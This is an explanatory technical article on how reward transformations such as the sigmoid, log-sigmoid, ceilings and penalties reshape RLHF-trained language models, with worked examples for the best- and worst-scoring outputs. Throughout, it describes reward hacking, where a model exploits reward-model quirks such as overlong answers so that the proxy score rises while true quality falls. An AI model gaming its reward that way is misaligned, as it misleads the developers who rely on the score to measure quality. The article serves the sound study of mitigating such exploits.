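# Reward transformations in language model fine-tuning and their effect on the best- and worst-scoring outputs

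## What changes when the reward is transformed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on a score that stands in for human judgement. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the raw reward r. Training then makes responses with a high r more common. Developers can train on r directly or first pass it through a function f, called a reward transformation. One example is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The function f is usually increasing, so it preserves the ranking of responses, but it changes the gaps between their scores. Those gaps determine how far training shifts probability from one response to another.

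### Where the reward comes from

Reward models usually learn from pairs. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Developers fit r by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons, a procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, a lead of 4.6 gives it 99% and a lead of 6.9 gives it 99.9%. Near 100%, small gains in probability therefore require large increases in the lead, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same increase as going from 50% to about 91%.

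The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of r. A score of 3 may therefore belong to a good answer on one prompt and a poor answer on another.

### The ideal result of training

Fine-tuning begins from a starting model, π0, which developers have usually already trained on demonstrations of good answers. Write π0(y|x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the same probability under the model in training. The standard objective is to maximise

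E[f(r(x, y))] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Setting f(r) = r gives raw-reward training, the baseline against which any transformation has to justify itself.

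Without the KL penalty, the best possible model gives its single top-scoring response every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). The penalty also keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

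π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(f(r(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives f(r) = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z. Put that in place of f(r) in the objective, and the terms in π0 cancel:

objective = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal model. Several recent papers rely on this result, including *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), which contains a similar proof. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses Lagrange multipliers instead, which gives some intuition. At the optimum, f(r) − β log(π*/π0) has the same value for every response, so moving a small amount of probability from one response to another changes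 the expected transformed reward and the penalty by the same amount.

The formula is easiest to read on two responses to the same prompt, because Z(x) drops out:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₀|x) = π0(y₁|x)/π0(y₀|x) · exp((f(r₁) − f(r₀))/β)

Training multiplies the odds of the first response against the second by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the first response's transformed reward minus the second's. A response that the starting model π0 almost never gives therefore needs a large gap to become common.

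*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with β = 1 in which the reference response is already good, a second response beats it 99% of the time and a third beats it 99.9% of the time. A human reader would see little difference between the second and the third, but their raw rewards differ by 2.3, so training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the third against the second by about 10. If f is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, the factor is 1.01. The same f changes little at the bottom of the scale, where the raw and transformed rewards both give a factor of about 10 between a response that beats the reference 1% of the time and one that beats it 0.1% of the time.

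### Shifting, scaling and bending

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies each response's weight and Z(x) by the same factor, so π* does not change. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma for any shift that depends only on the prompt. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ran an ablation that subtracted a reference score from the raw reward and changed nothing else, performance stayed the same.

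Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the ideal solution as dividing β by c, since exp(c·r/β) = exp(r/(β/c)). Doubling the reward, for example, is the same as halving β. In terms of the ideal solution, a team that reports a gain from rescaling its rewards has therefore found a better KL coefficient. For the same reason, a value such as β = 0.1 means little unless the spread of the reward is also given.

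A nonlinear f makes the effective KL coefficient vary with the reward, which no choice of β can do. For two responses with nearby scores, f(r₁) − f(r₀) is roughly f′(r) · (r₁ − r₀), where f′ is the slope of f at that point. Training therefore changes their relative odds about as much as raw-reward training with a KL coefficient of β/f′(r) would. Where f is steep, this coefficient is small and training separates the two responses sharply. If f is nearly flat, which is called saturation, the coefficient is very large and the relative odds stay close to their values under π0. In both cases, if r₁ is above r₀, the odds still move towards y₁, only by a different factor.

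Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It depends only on the order of the rewards, so no increasing transformation of a single reward can change its output.

A nonlinear transformation also makes training sensitive to constants added to the reward. Such a constant would otherwise cancel, but now it moves responses to a steeper or flatter part of the curve. This is why a reference score is usually subtracted before the transformation is applied.

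### The two tails and overoptimisation

Reward transformations are of interest because of how they affect outputs with extreme rewards. The low tail is the set of rare outputs with very low reward, such as a support chatbot's insult to a customer who asked about a late parcel. The high tail is the set of rare outputs with very high reward. Some of these are excellent, but others exploit a quirk of the reward model, as when a yes-or-no question gets a two-page reply because longer answers tended to win in the comparison data. Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report having seen overlong answers from models trained in this way.

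Their paper is also the classic measurement of the general effect. Human labels are expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They used best-of-N sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy score kept climbing.

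With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted the curve

gold score = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and beyond that point more training makes the answers worse. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so a later peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. If the proxy were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, harder optimisation would still raise true quality slowly, though by less than the proxy score rose. The unfamiliar responses sit in the high tail of the proxy score, so a transformation that flattens there reduces the incentive to seek them. But no increasing f changes the ranking, so an exploit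 that the reward model scores above an honest answer stays above it.

When the researchers varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, changing the penalty weight β, or equivalently rescaling the reward, only moves a model along a fixed curve of gold score against divergence. A nonlinear transformation favors different responses at the same divergence, so it might put the model on a different curve, which would be more useful than choosing a good stopping point.

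Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their largest dataset was 500 times the size of the smallest, which raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. The measured peaks followed the predicted form closely, but the experiments reweighted or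 selected existing responses and did not train a language model against the proxies. On this account, even large increases in data postpone overoptimisation only modestly, so a team with plenty of labels still has to decide how to treat high scores.

### Comparing models that have moved equally far

A fair test of a transformation must compare two trained models with the same KL divergence from the starting model, π0. This is called a matched-KL comparison. A small example with invented numbers shows why it is needed. The starting model has four possible responses to a prompt, and we apply the formula for π* with the raw reward and with f(r) = log σ(r).

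| Response | Raw reward | Starting model | Raw reward, β = 2 | log σ(r), β = 2 | log σ(r), β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | −4 | 1% | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.00004% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 80% | 54% | 76% | 45% |
| Good | 2 | 18% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Suspiciously high | 6 | 1% | 13% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| KL from the start | | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

With β = 2 for both rewards, the suspicious response stays rare under the transformed reward, but the terrible one is twice as common as under the raw reward. This happens because the transformation compresses the rewards, so the model hardly moves from its starting point. Lowering β to 0.35 for the transformed reward lets the model move as far as it did under the raw reward. The terrible response then almost disappears, the good one becomes the most common, and the suspicious one rises from 1% to 4%, compared with 13% under the raw reward.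 It rises at all because its score is still the highest.

In practice, Wang and colleagues also had to use a smaller KL coefficient, β, with the transformed reward to reach a given divergence. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model at many values of β and compared the rewards of responses from raw and transformed runs with about the same divergence. The transformed runs had fewer very low and very high scores. These scores came from the reward model used in training, so having fewer very high ones does not by itself show that the answers were better. To compare quality, the team evaluated the responses with a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model, and the transformed runs did better by both measures at every level of divergence.

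Comparing two runs at matched KL divergence is most informative when they share an algorithm and differ only in f. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to achieve a similar rise in the proxy score, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward.

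### What a training run reaches

The figure of 0.00004% in the table is a property of the formula, and no ordinary training run would deliver it. Training does not compute π*. It draws responses from the current model and adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

E[(f(r(x, y)) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

This is the policy gradient, where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in parameters that makes response y more likely, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. A sampled response becomes more likely if it scores above b and less likely if it scores below b, in proportion to the difference. The KL penalty subtracts β log(π/π0) from the reward.

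The average is taken over responses sampled from the current model. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a bad response therefore loses probability directly only when it is sampled. Otherwise it can lose probability indirectly, because other responses gain probability and the total must stay at one, or because training has discouraged something similar. The transformation determines how strongly training corrects a sampled response, but not whether that response is sampled. A training run that draws a million independent responses has a 37% chance of missing a failure with a probability of one in a million, while a service that answers a billion queries would produce that failure about a thousand times. As training succeeds, failures become rarer and are sampled even less often.

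Every transformation therefore raises the questions of what the ideal solution does to each kind of response and how much of that effect a finite run achieves. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction between choosing a target distribution and approximating it, and note that either step can fail while the other succeeds. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest average reward attainable at each level of divergence on one safety task and one summarisation task, and compared it with real runs. Best-of-N sampling came close to the limit, but PPO and GRPO, another widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well short.

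So a transformation can improve results without improving the target π*. For instance, subtracting a reference score can make the gradient less noisy while leaving π* unchanged. If an experiment reports only the final win rate, readers can't tell whether the transformation improved the target or the optimization.

A developer can approximate the ideal solution, π*, with little compute before any training. They draw many responses from the starting model, score them, and weight each by exp(f(r)/β). Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 responses per prompt. The estimate is good for common responses and moderate shifts, but a failure that never occurs among the 8,192 gets no weight, so this method also misses the far end of the low tail.

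## Choosing the shape of the transformation

The shape of the transformation f determines where on the reward scale it is steep, and so where it separates responses strongly. Let z = r − r_ref be the centred reward, where r is the raw reward and r_ref is a reference score, usually the score of a starting-model response to the same prompt.

The table lists the main shapes. A function is concave where its slope falls as the score rises, and convex where its slope grows.

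| Transformation | Slope | Range | Curvature | Very low scores | Very high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, z | 1 | unlimited | straight | full separation | full separation |
| Ceiling, min(z, c) | 1, then 0 above c | no floor, top c | concave | as raw | all tie |
| Two-sided clip to [−c, c] | 1 inside, 0 outside | −c to c | convex at the lower corner, concave at the upper | all tie | all tie |
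| Sigmoid, σ(z) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), at most 1/4 | 0 to 1 | convex below 0, concave above | almost tie | almost tie |
| tanh(z) | 1 − tanh²(z), at most 1 | −1 to 1 | convex below 0, concave above | almost tie, sooner than with the sigmoid | almost tie, sooner than with the sigmoid |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(z) | 1 − σ(z) | no floor, top 0 | concave | almost as raw | almost tie |
| Exponential penalty, r − a·exp(−kr) | 1 + ak·exp(−kr) | unlimited | concave | separation grows as scores fall | as raw |
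| Fixed penalty, r − a if r < t | 1, with a jump of a at t | unlimited | straight on both sides of the jump | as raw, but all a lower | as raw |

The table excludes quantile transformations because they replace the score with its rank. It also excludes running standardisation and min-max scaling because at any given moment they only shift and rescale the raw reward.

### Ceilings and clipping

Under the raw reward, an improvement from 7 to 8 counts as much as one from −6 to −5. A ceiling at c leaves rewards below c unchanged and gives no extra reward for gains above it. With c = 2, a good answer at 3 and an exploit at 9 both receive a reward of 2, so the ratio of their probabilities in the ideal solution π* is the same as in the starting model.

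*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several ceilings on the uncentred reward, including min(r, 5), and found less reward hacking with lower ones. But preference data do not determine the absolute level of r, so a ceiling of 5 may take effect immediately on one prompt and never on another.

A two-sided clip adds a floor, so a terrible answer can get the same reward as a merely bad one. Fu and colleagues tested a version that limits rewards to within one standard deviation of a running mean. If rewards follow a bell curve, this clips about a third of them. The ceiling also rises with the mean as scores improve during training, so it sets no lasting limit. This clip did not prevent reward hacking in their experiments.

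### Sigmoid and tanh

The slope of the sigmoid peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and falls to 0.0025 at z = −6 and 0.0003 at z = 8. Fu and colleagues call the reward σ(r − r_ref) Preference as Reward (PAR), because it equals the reward model's estimated probability that the response is preferred to the reference. They propose that the transformed reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off.

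Their argument for the second rule is that the model starts as a copy of the one that wrote the reference responses, so its centred rewards begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The slope then shrinks as scores climb into the region where they found hacking more likely.

The first rule concerns the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward still to come. Very large rewards make the critic's targets hard to fit, and its errors feed into the updates of the language model. Fu and colleagues prove that if every per-token reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. But in their set-up the transformed reward arrives only once, at the last token, so if we ignore the KL penalty, the total lies between 0 and 1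 and its variance cannot exceed 1/4. Dividing the raw reward by ten would cut its variance by a factor of a hundred, but it would not stop the reward from growing during training.

Both rules describe the right half of the sigmoid. The left half starts nearly flat and steepens toward the middle. Raising a response's score from −6 to −4 adds 0.016 to the transformed reward, while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 0.46. A sigmoid therefore stops rewarding exploits, but it also barely separates bad answers from terrible ones.

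The tanh function has the same weakness, but nearer the centre. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, it is a sigmoid that saturates at half the distance from the centre and is stretched to run from −1 to 1. The stretching is equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient, β, but the earlier saturation changes the curve's shape. In general, σ(kz) has a maximum slope of k/4 and saturates k times closer to the centre. Fu and colleagues tried k = 2 and k = 3, as well as a steep curve shifted to the right, σ(3(z − 3)). At z = 0 the shifted curve has a slope of only 0.0004, several hundred times less than the ordinary sigmoid, so the model gets almost no signal at the start, and its early win rates were lower.

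### Log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed the log-sigmoid-centred transformation (LSC), log σ(z) with z = r − r_ref, which they derive from a definition of a good answer that depends on the reference score. Its slope is 0.998 at z = −6, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.0003 at z = 8. Because log σ(z) = −log(1 + exp(−z)), the function never differs from min(z, 0) by more than log 2, or about 0.69. It is in effect a smooth ceiling at the reference score that keeps high-scoring responses in order, whereas a hard ceiling would make them tie.

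Well above the reference, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid have nearly the same shape, because each falls short of its maximum by about exp(−z). The choice between them therefore matters mostly for low scores.

For low rewards, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line of slope 1, so at a given β it separates terrible answers from bad ones no more than the raw reward does. Its advantage is that it allows a lower β at matched KL, because, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out, a saturated reward stops using up KL divergence. The lower β increases the pressure on all answers that score below the reference.

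### Extra penalties for low scores

Zhao and colleagues used r − a·exp(−kr) as a baseline for their own method, which adds a training term that lowers the probability of low-reward outputs. If that term uses samples from the model being trained, it is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of exp(−kr) from the reward. The exact multiple varies by prompt, but the baseline uses the same constant a for every prompt.

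The penalty approaches zero at high scores, leaving the reward almost unchanged, so it does not protect against exploits. At low scores, the penalty grows very fast. With a = 1 and k = 0.3, a reward of −7 becomes about −15. With k = 1, it becomes about −1,100, and a single sampled response could dominate an update. Zhao and colleagues tested values of both constants from 0.1 to 10 and usually got their best results with a between 0.3 and 3 and k between 0.3 and 1.

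The table gives this penalty in terms of r because no reference score was subtracted. Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt has the same effect as multiplying a by exp(−kc). If the reward model scores every output for a prompt 3 points lower, a penalty with k = 1 is therefore about 20 times as large.

A fixed penalty is easier to control. It subtracts a constant a from every reward below a threshold t, which multiplies the odds of each acceptable response against each unacceptable one by a further factor of exp(a/β). Below t the slope is still 1, so the penalty separates unacceptable responses from each other only as much as the raw reward does. In preliminary tests on a model with 135 million parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that the fixed penalty performed about as well as the exponential one.

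### How far a bounded reward can move the model

Suppose f always lies between 0 and 1, as with a sigmoid. In the formula for π*, the factor exp(f/β) then lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z(x) is its average over responses from the starting model, so it lies between the same two values. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−1/β) ≤ π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β)

If the transformed reward has a range of width B, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(B/β), whatever its raw reward. For a range of width 1, the factor is exp(1/β). The KL divergence is the average of log(π*/π0), so it cannot exceed B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of the same order in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* and use it to justify limiting the reward.

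At β = 1, a response can lose at most 63% of its starting probability. An abusive answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand prompts would therefore still appear more than once in three thousand prompts, even if its raw reward were −100. This limit protects real failures as much as it protects good responses that the reward model scores badly by mistake.

The limit can be irrelevant at the KL coefficients used in practice. Fu and colleagues compared transformations at β = 0.005, where the limit, exp(1/β), is about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The sigmoid also saturates at a higher z when β is small. A response with a high z can gain at most about exp(−z) more in transformed reward, which is smaller than β once z exceeds log(1/β). For β = 0.005 that point is z = 5.3, where the reward model already gives the response a 99.5% chance of beating the reference. In the ideal solution, then, the sigmoid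 would still strongly favor a response with a 99% chance over one with a 95% chance. Even among low-scoring responses, it would multiply the odds of a response at z = −2 against one at z = −6 by more than ten billion.

A real run at β = 0.005 stops long before it reaches that point, so the size of its updates along the way matters. If the policy gradient uses a baseline equal to the transformed reward at z = 0, a response at z = −6 receives three times the correction of one at z = −2 under the raw reward. The ratio is 3.7 under the log-sigmoid, only 1.3 under the sigmoid, and 6.7 under the exponential penalty z − exp(−z/2).

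The sigmoid still separates bad answers from good ones. Once typical responses reach z = 4, the baseline is about 0.98. A response at −2 then gets a weight of −0.86, while an exploit at 8 gets only +0.02. Under the raw reward, the weights would be −6 and +4. Late in training, the sigmoid therefore makes nearly all of the update act on failures, as long as the model still samples some. Algorithms that rescale these weights within a batch can undo part of this effect.

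### Five outputs at the same divergence

A constructed example shows how the shapes differ when the model can move only a limited distance. One prompt has five possible outputs, labelled terrible, bad, ordinary, good and suspicious. Their centred rewards are −6, −2, 0, 2 and 8, and their starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.19, 0.50, 0.28 and 0.02.

Under the raw reward with β = 1, the weight of each output is its starting probability times exp(z):

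- terrible: 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025
- bad: 0.19 × 0.135 = 0.026
- ordinary: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50
- good: 0.28 × 7.39 = 2.07
- suspicious: 0.02 × 2,981 = 59.6

The weights add up to 62.2, so the suspicious output takes 59.6/62.2, or about 96%. The KL divergence from the starting model is 3.6.

The log-sigmoid is simple to compute at β = 1, because exp(log σ(z)) is σ(z). Each output's weight is its starting probability times its estimated chance of beating the reference. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. For the five outputs here, the weights are 0.000025, 0.0226, 0.25, 0.2466 and 0.0200, which add up to 0.539. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.005%, 4.2%, 46.4%, 45.7% and 3.7%. The sum of π* log(π*/π0) over the five outputs is 0.149, far below the 3.6 for the raw reward.

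To compare the shapes at the same KL divergence, we choose β for each of the others in the next table so that its divergence is also 0.149. The divergence falls as β rises, so a simple numerical search finds the right β.

| Transformation | β | Terrible (−6) | Bad (−2) | Ordinary (0) | Good (2) | Suspicious (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 1% | 19% | 50% | 28% | 2% |
| Raw reward | 4.26 | 0.20% | 9.9% | 41.7% | 37.3% | 10.9% |
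| Fixed penalty of 10 below −4 | 4.31 | 0.02% | 10.0% | 41.9% | 37.3% | 10.7% |
| Exponential penalty, z − exp(−z/2) | 5.27 | 0.007% | 8.1% | 42.9% | 39.6% | 9.4% |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.00 | 0.005% | 4.2% | 46.4% | 45.7% | 3.7% |
| Ceiling at 2 | 2.45 | 0.07% | 6.7% | 39.6% | 50.1% | 3.6% |
| Sigmoid | 0.47 | 0.27% | 6.6% | 39.2% | 49.4% | 4.5% |
| tanh | 1.16 | 0.33% | 6.5% | 39.2% | 50.3% | 3.7% |
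| Clip to [−2, 2] | 2.40 | 0.34% | 6.5% | 39.2% | 50.4% | 3.6% |
| Step between 0 and 2 | 0.91 | 0.62% | 11.9% | 31.2% | 52.5% | 3.8% |

Every shape that flattens at the top keeps the suspicious output below 5%, compared with 10.9% under the raw reward. The shapes differ much more at the bottom. The sigmoid leaves the terrible output at 0.27%, compared with 0.20% under the raw reward, and more than 50 times the figure for the log-sigmoid. Using a sigmoid to stop reward hacking can therefore produce more of the worst outputs than training on the raw reward.

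The reason is that σ(−6) and σ(−2) differ by only 0.117. Dividing this by β = 0.47 gives 0.25, so training multiplies the odds of the bad output against the terrible one by 1.3, compared with 2.6 for the raw reward and 48 for the log-sigmoid. The sigmoid does lower the probability of the bad output more than the raw reward, from 19% to 6.6% instead of to 9.9%. A test set that groups all low-scoring answers together would therefore show an improvement and hide how little the terrible output falls relative to the bad one.

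The raw reward is at a disadvantage in this example because much of its divergence goes to the suspicious output. If that output did not exist and the other four kept their proportions, the raw reward would leave the terrible output at 0.07% and the sigmoid would leave it at 0.28% for the same divergence. The sigmoid would then be at a larger disadvantage in suppressing the terrible output, and there would be no exploit for it to suppress. These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the terrible output scored −3, for example, the sigmoid would still have some slope there.

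### The case for a step

The last row of the table is a step function, the limit of a sigmoid as it gets steeper. It gives a reward of 1 to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. It does worst on the terrible output, but Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that a step is the best possible shape for any reward limited to between 0 and B.

They treat the transformed reward as something the developer is free to choose in order to maximise the average of r, which they take to be the user's true utility. Raising the transformed reward of response y slightly changes that average at the rate

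π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − average r) / β

The rate is positive for responses that score above the current average and negative for those that score below it. The developer should therefore raise the first group to B and lower the second to 0. The threshold between the groups is the average reward of the resulting model. In the five-output example, that average is 1.08, which lies between the scores of the ordinary output and the good one.

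However, the theorem holds the range of the reward fixed and doesn't show which shape is best at a given KL divergence. The raw reward is best in that case, because the ideal solution for r has the highest average r of any model at the same divergence. In the example, that average is 1.41. Much of it comes from the suspicious output, so whether 1.41 is better than 1.08 depends on whether the reward model scores that output correctly. The proof assumes that r is correct everywhere, so the bound B is the only defence against hacking.

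Wang, Lin and colleagues motivate their approach with an example of two answers with utilities 1 and 2. Replacing these rewards with 0 and 3 raises the probability of the better answer from 23% to 69%. With only two answers, though, any increasing transformation only changes the gap between their rewards, so training on the original rewards with a third of the KL coefficient gives the same result.

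In practice, the paper softens the step to B·σ(α(r − m)), where m is the threshold and α sets the steepness, because a hard step jumps at the threshold and gives many different responses the same reward. The paper compares this curve with the ceiling min(r, B), which it criticises for treating the best answers like merely acceptable ones. The softened step reached higher average rewards. However, the tests steered an 8-billion-parameter model during generation without training it, and used the same reward model for steering and scoring. They also used the same β for both curves instead of matching the divergence, so part of the gain may come from a larger spread of rewards.

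### Curvature and risk

Economists call a decision-maker risk-averse if they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. Maximizing the average of a concave function of the outcome produces this preference, and using a convex function produces the opposite. Language model training maximizes the average of the transformed reward f over randomly sampled responses, so for the same average reward, a concave f favors consistent rewards and a convex f favors variable ones.

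A model that always scores −3 has the same average raw reward as one that scores −6 half the time and 0 the other half. The average log-sigmoid is −3.05 for the steady model and −3.35 for the erratic one, so training on the log-sigmoid favours the steady model. The average sigmoid is 0.05 for the steady model and 0.25 for the erratic one, so training on the sigmoid favours the erratic model, even though half its answers are terrible. This happens because the sigmoid is convex below its centre.

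The usual measure of risk aversion is −f″/f′, the rate at which the slope falls relative to its size. It is zero for the raw reward. For the sigmoid it equals tanh(z/2), which runs from −1 at the bottom to +1 at the top. For the log-sigmoid it equals σ(z), which is close to zero far below the reference. The log-sigmoid is therefore risk-averse around and above the reference but nearly risk-neutral between bad and terrible answers. The exponential penalty has the reverse pattern, with risk aversion approaching k at very low scores and zero at high ones. It is the only smooth shape in the first table whose risk aversion rises as scores fall.

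None of these functions accounts for how harmful an answer is. The raw reward reflects how likely annotators are to prefer an answer to the reference response, and a score of −6 means they would almost certainly choose the reference. An answer in the wrong language and instructions for mixing dangerous chemicals might both get that score. A steeper slope at the bottom treats the two alike, so training can discourage the dangerous instructions more strongly only if the reward model scores them lower.

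### Adding several rewards

Curvature also matters when a developer adds up scores from several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties with one that does so 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither response. The log-sigmoids of the rewards sum to log 0.81 for the first response and log 0.45 for the second. At β = 1, training on these sums multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by 1.8. If the judgements on the two properties are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the log probability that a response is good on both.

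A sum of sigmoids also favours the balanced response in this case, by a factor of 1.4, but below the reference it favours the unbalanced one. A response with centred rewards of −3 for both helpfulness and harmlessness gets a total of 0.09, while one with 0 for helpfulness and −6 for harmlessness gets 0.50. Even best-of-N sampling can select a different response if a developer transforms several rewards before adding them.

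## Choosing the reference score

The reference score r_ref sets where on the reward scale a curved transformation bends. Reward models usually learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so developers have to choose r_ref separately for each prompt.

### The offset that comparisons leave open

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. Adding the same offset C(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves these differences unchanged, so comparisons don't determine C(x). Its value depends on incidental factors such as the network's initial weights and how it generalises from other prompts.

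Changing the offset does not affect the ideal solution when training on raw rewards, but it can when the rewards are transformed nonlinearly. For example, if the scores of an ordinary answer and a good one differ by 2, changing the offset shifts both equally and the raw difference stays at 2, but the difference between the transformed scores can change.

| Ordinary answer | Good answer | Gap in r | Gap in σ(r) | Gap in log σ(r) |
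|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | 2 | 0.041 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.381 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

In every row, the reward model gives the good answer an 88% chance of beating the ordinary one, but the uncentred sigmoid separates them about 66 times as strongly in the second row as in the third. Changing the KL coefficient β cannot correct this, because all prompts share the same β. Subtracting the score of another response to the same prompt corrects it, because C(x) then cancels again.

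Comparing answers to different prompts could also reduce the problem. The Bradley–Terry model allows such pairs, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, and they would put all the scores on a common scale, with only one constant undetermined for the whole dataset. The paper favours them for a different reason. Their answers differ more in quality on average, and annotators can order them more reliably. Even on a common scale, a single reference would suit few prompts, because the model's best answers to a hard question might all score below it and its worst answers to an easy question might all score above it.

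Labels on single responses are another option. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) add labels for whether a response clears a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, in effect grading it bad, normal or good. Their reward model predicts a mean score r and a standard deviation s for each response, and they prove that two thresholds are enough to determine both. For example, if 84% of judgements put a response above τ₁ = −1 and 50% put it above τ₂ = 1, then r = 1 and s = 2. A developer could use τ₂ as the reference score for such a model. In the experiments, however, the labels came from external reward models or from language models acting as judges. An external reward model trained on pairs has a per-prompt offset. Fang and colleagues subtract only the average score of the whole training set, which does not remove that offset.

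### Deriving the log-sigmoid-centred transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues begin with a yes-or-no variable G that records whether a response is good. Their goal is a model that produces the starting model's responses, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the target is

p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π0(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)

One could sample from this target by drawing responses from the starting model, testing each one and discarding the failures. To control how strict the test is, they raise the probability of passing to the power 1/β:

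π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β)

The ideal solution of KL-regularised training is π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(f/β). The two expressions match if

f = log p(G = 1 | x, y)

The remaining step is to get this probability from a reward model. If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad, a model trained on those labels would output the log-odds that a response is good, and f would be log σ(r) with no reference score. Comparisons provide no such number, so Wang, Nagpal and colleagues define a response as good if it beats a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model this happens with probability σ(r − r_ref), which gives the log-sigmoid-centred transformation (LSC):

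f = log σ(r − r_ref)

The derivation explains the factor of 1.01 in the earlier example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, this factor is the ratio of the two responses' probabilities of being good, 0.999/0.99.

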